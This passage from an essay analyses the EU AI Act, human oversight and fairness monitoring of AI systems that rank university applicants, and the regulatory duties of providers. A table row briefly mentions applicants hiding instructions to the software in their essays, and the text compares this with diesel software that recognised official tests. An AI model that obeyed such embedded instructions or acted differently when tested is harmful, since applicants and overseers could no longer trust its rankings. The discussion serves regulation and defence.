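*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) also distinguishes taking part in a decision from overseeing it. When a human is "in the loop", the process can't produce a decision without her. An overseer stands outside a process that would run without her, and steps in when something goes wrong. Someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without examining any of them is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux think that such a person might satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 14 of the AI Act goes further by requiring oversight to be effective.

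If no rejection goes out until Unica approves it, she has both roles. She then checks a process that she also helps to run, which can lead to conflicts of interest and automation bias. Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish people who correct single results from people who look for problems across many decisions and people who enforce legal duties. Func-fairness would suit Unica's work on single cases, and FairMon's group statistics would suit a colleague who looks at the whole intake. However, adding overseers can also diffuse responsibility, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers.

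### Testing whether oversight works

A regulator would need a way to tell whether Unica's oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether she has had suitable training and been warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Using a checklist takes little effort, but Unica could satisfy every item and still overlook Alexa.

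In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad results and corrected them properly. At the university, a tester could plant unfair scores among the real ones and count how many Unica catches and how many fair scores she wrongly overrides. Such studies are expensive and need specialists, and their results may not apply to another university. It's also unclear whether to repeat them after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer.

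Neither approach settles what counts as a fair score. Fairness has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once. Langer and Baum both worked on the 2023 monitor, yet in their paper with Lazar they ask whether a fairness monitor succeeds if it detects only one kind of violation. If the tester planted only violations of func-fairness, a good result would show that Unica can use the monitor, but not that she can protect applicants from discrimination in general. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it was the best one possible.

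### A legal duty to monitor?

Biewer and colleagues argue that the law requires technical measures such as their monitor if nothing else can make human oversight effective. They wrote this when the Act was still a draft, but the final Article 14 also demands effective oversight, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Their condition may not be met, since a university could hire more staff or give up the scoring software. Nobody has yet shown that the monitor makes oversight effective, and the researchers do not claim that it is ready for real use.

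The monitor might be useful in court sooner. Someone who sues for discrimination normally has to prove the facts, which is very hard when they lie inside complex software. Under EU case law, the burden of proof can shift to the other side if there are initial signs of discrimination and the claimant would otherwise have no effective way to enforce the ban on it. Biewer and colleagues argue that a monitor's findings could provide those initial signs. But they also suggest limiting applicants' access to them, because people could copy small changes from their invented counterparts to get a better score. Alexa might then have a good claim and never learn of the evidence for it. Releasing the findings after the admissions round would help her, although next year's applicants could still use them to game the system.

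## The EU AI Act: what Hermanns supports and what he finds unclear

Hermanns bases his case for binding rules on how machine learning works. Training adjusts a system to reduce its total errors over all its examples, so common cases affect the result most. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants have had an ordinary school career and 100 have not. A program that judges 97% of the first group and 77% of the second correctly is right 950 times. A program that judges 99% and 69% correctly is right 960 times. Training for overall accuracy will favour the second program, although it makes more mistakes about the unusual applicants.

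Hermanns told Steffen that people should use such systems where bad results in unusual cases don't matter, "but only there". He placed himself on "the dystopian side" for this reason, and conceded that this might sound like German scepticism.

Developers can instead train a system to do well for the group it serves worst. They would have to know which groups to look at, though, and an applicant with a rare combination of circumstances may belong to none of them. Human admissions officers misjudge unusual applicants too. But in *Let's Talk AI*, an overview of the interview series, Steffen, Lee and Steffen (2025) point out that people's biases differ and might balance out, whereas an AI system can spread one bias at any scale.

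Hermanns thinks the AI Act has some chance of becoming a blueprint for countries outside Europe, which could bring many of the feared effects of AI under control. He accepts that it will mean more regulatory work, documentation and standardised testing for the software industry, but he also expects companies to improve the way they design software. However, documentation can also become a routine that nobody reads. In Saarland University's press release *What does the EU's recent AI Act mean in practice?* (2024), he calls the Act a successful attempt to regulate AI in "a reasonable and fair way" and sees "little risk" that it will make Europe fall behind. He argues that most software is barely affected and that research remains unrestricted.

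### Which software the Act covers

The press release announced *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) as a guide for programmers with no time to read the Act's 144 pages. The paper starts with whether a program counts as AI. Under Article 3, an AI system is one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It must have some autonomy, and it may, but need not, adapt after release. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

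The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on this definition in February 2025. They show what counts as AI mostly by example. A chess program that searches through moves with a hand-written scoring rule is not AI, and neither is a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature. An expert system for medical diagnosis can be AI, even though people supplied its knowledge, because it infers conclusions from that knowledge.

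On this reading, the diesel software would probably fall outside the Act, since engineers wrote the rules by which it recognised the official test. Hermanns and colleagues note that the Act also largely exempts vehicles, which have their own approval law. A car with a neural network that had learned to recognise the test would contain an AI system, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems would not apply to it directly. Instead, EU lawmakers have to take those duties into account when they write new rules for vehicles.

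The definition has a similar effect on software that evaluates people. If a personnel manager decides how many points each qualification earns and a program adds them up, the program probably doesn't count as AI, even if the points are unfair. Discrimination law still applies to it, but the Act's requirements for documentation and oversight do not.

For programs that do count as AI, the duties depend mainly on the use. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. Most of its requirements concern high-risk systems, which come in two groups:

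- AI in products that already need outside approval under certain EU safety laws, such as many medical devices
- AI for listed uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing

Hermanns contrasts software that filters job applications, which is high-risk, with software that controls the opponents in a computer game, which developers can sell without worrying about the Act. His co-author Sarah Sterz expects that most developers and users "won't really notice much of a difference".

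A system on the list is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. This exception might cover software that converts application forms into a common format, but it would not cover software that evaluates the applicants, because systems that profile people are never exempt.

### What the provider must do

The Act calls the company that develops and markets a system its provider, and the organisation that uses it, here a university, its deployer. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements that a high-risk system must meet:

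| Article | Requirement | Example for software that ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Ask how applicants with foreign degrees might fare |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Check whether past admissions favoured some groups |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the launch | Describe the model, the data and the tests |
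| 12 | Record events automatically | Log each ranking so that someone can reconstruct it |
| 13 | Give the deployer clear instructions | State for which applicants the ranking is less reliable |
| 14 | Make effective human oversight possible | Let an employee interpret and override a ranking |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and security | Resist applicants who hide instructions to the software in their essays |

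Sterz compares the logs to the flight recorder of an aircraft. They help to explain a failure afterwards but don't prevent one.

Few of these requirements contain a number. An engineer can compare a car's exhaust with a limit of 80 mg/km, but Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 10 requires data that are "sufficiently representative". Proofs and tests need precise specifications, and the Act leaves most of these for others to write.

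Technical standards are supposed to fill the gap. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has officially recognised, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. For logging, transparency and human oversight, that standard will be EN 18229-1, which was still under development in February 2026, according to *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE. The standard will contain guidance on how to build oversight into a system and what skills overseers need. Hermanns and his colleagues warned in 2024 that programmers would have to rely on unfinished standards.

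The duties for admissions software were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards were late. The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A university can therefore still buy a new ranking system that doesn't meet Articles 9 to 15, and other countries cannot yet see how well Hermanns's blueprint works.

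### Who checks

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it has to pass a conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For admissions software, the provider carries out this assessment alone, whereas a new diesel model had to pass an official emissions test. The provider compares its own documentation with the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Outside examiners are compulsory mainly for AI in products that already required them, and for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features.

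Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and the provider knows the system best. It may work well against honest mistakes, but it is weaker against a provider that wants to hide something, because the provider writes the evidence.

Authorities can check later by demanding the documentation and the training data, and the source code if other ways of checking have failed. Hermanns wants everyone to have the right to inspect software. The Act gives part of that right to authorities, but not to owners or applicants. This access helps only if the authorities have experts who can analyse what they receive, and Hermanns found that Germany's vehicle authority lacked such experts.

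Hermanns and colleagues stress that the provider's duties continue after the sale. The provider must keep collecting data on how the system performs, correct faults and report serious incidents. If it changes the system in a way that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, it must repeat the assessment. The CE mark therefore doesn't certify the system permanently, and somebody has to track when a series of small updates adds up to a new system.

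### AutoRa: building on someone else's model

These duties are hardest to meet when the provider did not train the AI itself. Hermanns and colleagues illustrate this with AutoRa, a system that ranks applicants for admission and is built on a general-purpose AI model. Such models, which include large language models, can do many tasks and be built into other systems. The model behind AutoRa has no particular purpose until AutoRa's developer gives it one. Because that purpose is admissions, AutoRa is high-risk, and its developer is responsible for complying with all seven articles.

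Article 10 causes the most trouble. The model's maker trained it on an enormous amount of text, which may contain prejudices about schools, regions or nationalities. AutoRa's developer cannot check this text and may never see it. The Act requires the maker to publish a summary of the training content and to give developers documentation on the model, including where its data came from. The summary might show that the maker used online forums, but not what people wrote there about a particular university. The Act also calls for suppliers of parts for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and access that the buyer needs. A small developer has little power to negotiate this with one of the largest technology companies.

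Hermanns and colleagues caution against relying on fine-tuning, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, as a remedy. AutoRa's developer could collect 5,000 past applications for this purpose, check them for errors and bias, and document everything. But fine-tuning starts from what the model has already learned and may leave old associations in place. These associations are most likely to matter for applicants whose applications resemble none of the 5,000, so people far from the average are again the least protected.

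It is unclear which data Article 10 covers here. For systems developed without training a model, the Act applies the data rules only to the test data. A developer who only writes instructions for an existing model could argue that AutoRa falls under this exception. A regulator could reply that somebody trained the model, and that the exception was meant for software that involves no training. If the developer's reading prevailed, AutoRa would face the lightest data rules despite having the least transparent data.

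Without the training data, the developer can still submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name of a school, much as the fairness monitor does, and see whether the ranking changes. But the results may no longer hold if the model's maker replaces the model with a new version. AutoRa's developer then has to find out whether the rankings have changed, and whether the change is large enough to require a new assessment.

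### "Let them be fuzzy"

Hermanns told Steffen that some European rules are "a bit fuzzy" but that this is not a bad thing, because it makes them harder for big technology companies to evade. In the paper, he and his co-authors complain that the Act leaves programmers with considerable legal uncertainty. A broad rule leaves fewer loopholes for companies to exploit, but it also gives less guidance to developers who want to comply.

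The diesel case gives the first remark some support. Because the official test was precise, carmakers knew exactly what their software had to recognise. But the ban on defeat devices was vague, and the English High Court largely accepted the carmakers' narrow reading of it. A vague rule constrains a large company only if judges read it broadly, and large companies can afford to argue for a narrow reading.

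Small companies usually can't. AutoRa's developer has to decide whether its data are representative enough without knowing whether an authority will agree, and may spend too much on lawyers or give up the product. *The EU AI Act is a good start but falls short* (Sillberg, Siqueira De Cerqueira and colleagues, 2024), a review of 56 articles from industry and academia, also found complaints about how to interpret the Act and about specific requirements. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* used 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups to propose ways of making the law more certain without weakening its protection.

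The Act's design allows the law to state a broad duty and leave the details to standards, which a committee can revise faster than a parliament can change a law. A company that met the letter of a standard while evading its purpose would still be breaking the law. But until the standards are ready, developers have only the broad duty to follow.

### "Artificial imitation"

Steffen also asked Hermanns how far AI would get on a scale from 1, for systems like ChatGPT, to 10, for a general intelligence that surpasses humans. His best guess was a limit of 2 or 3. He called general intelligence "nonsense" and today's AI "artificial imitation at a large scale". He said such systems can combine words in new and surprising ways but don't understand them, so ChatGPT can print a "2" without knowing that it is a number.

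Other specialists in verification were sceptical too. In Ahrendt and Steffen (2026), *Let's Talk AI with Computer Science Expert Wolfgang Ahrendt*, Ahrendt also answered 3. He doubted that a self-driving car would expect a child to run after a ball that rolls into the road, since people know this from experience outside driving. But he added that a few years earlier he would not have expected ChatGPT either. Steffen and colleagues also ran a survey at the conference where Steffen filmed most of the interviews. Of the over 40 responses, half said AI was likely to surpass human capabilities, while 31% disagreed.

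Hermanns almost certainly made his forecast in October 2023. He mentions colleagues who were "here this week", so he was speaking at the conference, which ran from 23 to 28 October 2023 according to AISoLA's *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2023). The published text also refers to a paper from June 2024, because interviewees could edit their transcripts afterwards, as AISoLA's *Preface* (2025) explains. So he could have revised the forecast until the middle of 2024.

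AI has since gone well beyond it. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to many optimisation tasks. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. The scale has no units, and one proof doesn't show that AI surpasses people at everything. But a limit just above the ChatGPT of 2023 is no longer plausible. The proof does not settle whether such a system understands what it does.

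Hermanns's main argument for regulation still holds even though his forecast failed. It concerns how a system treats people who differ from most of its examples, and a more capable system can still treat them worse than others. Applicants have the same right not to suffer discrimination however capable the software is. Its errors may become rarer but also harder to notice, and more universities will want to use it. AutoRa's developer would have the same trouble with a better model's training data.

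His confidence in the Act as a remedy is more open to challenge. The Act's high-risk rules are based on what people use a system for, which makes sense if AI remains a collection of limited tools. The Act also sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose risks may come from their abilities rather than from any one use. Those duties would have mattered little if AI had stopped at 2 or 3. They matter much more now, and his argument about the average case does not help determine what they should contain.

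Human oversight also becomes harder if the software draws on more knowledge than the person overseeing it has. Hermanns's own field has a solution for mathematics. A program such as Lean can check each step of a formal proof mechanically, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. This works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want proved, whereas nobody has written an equally exact statement of what makes an admissions decision fair.
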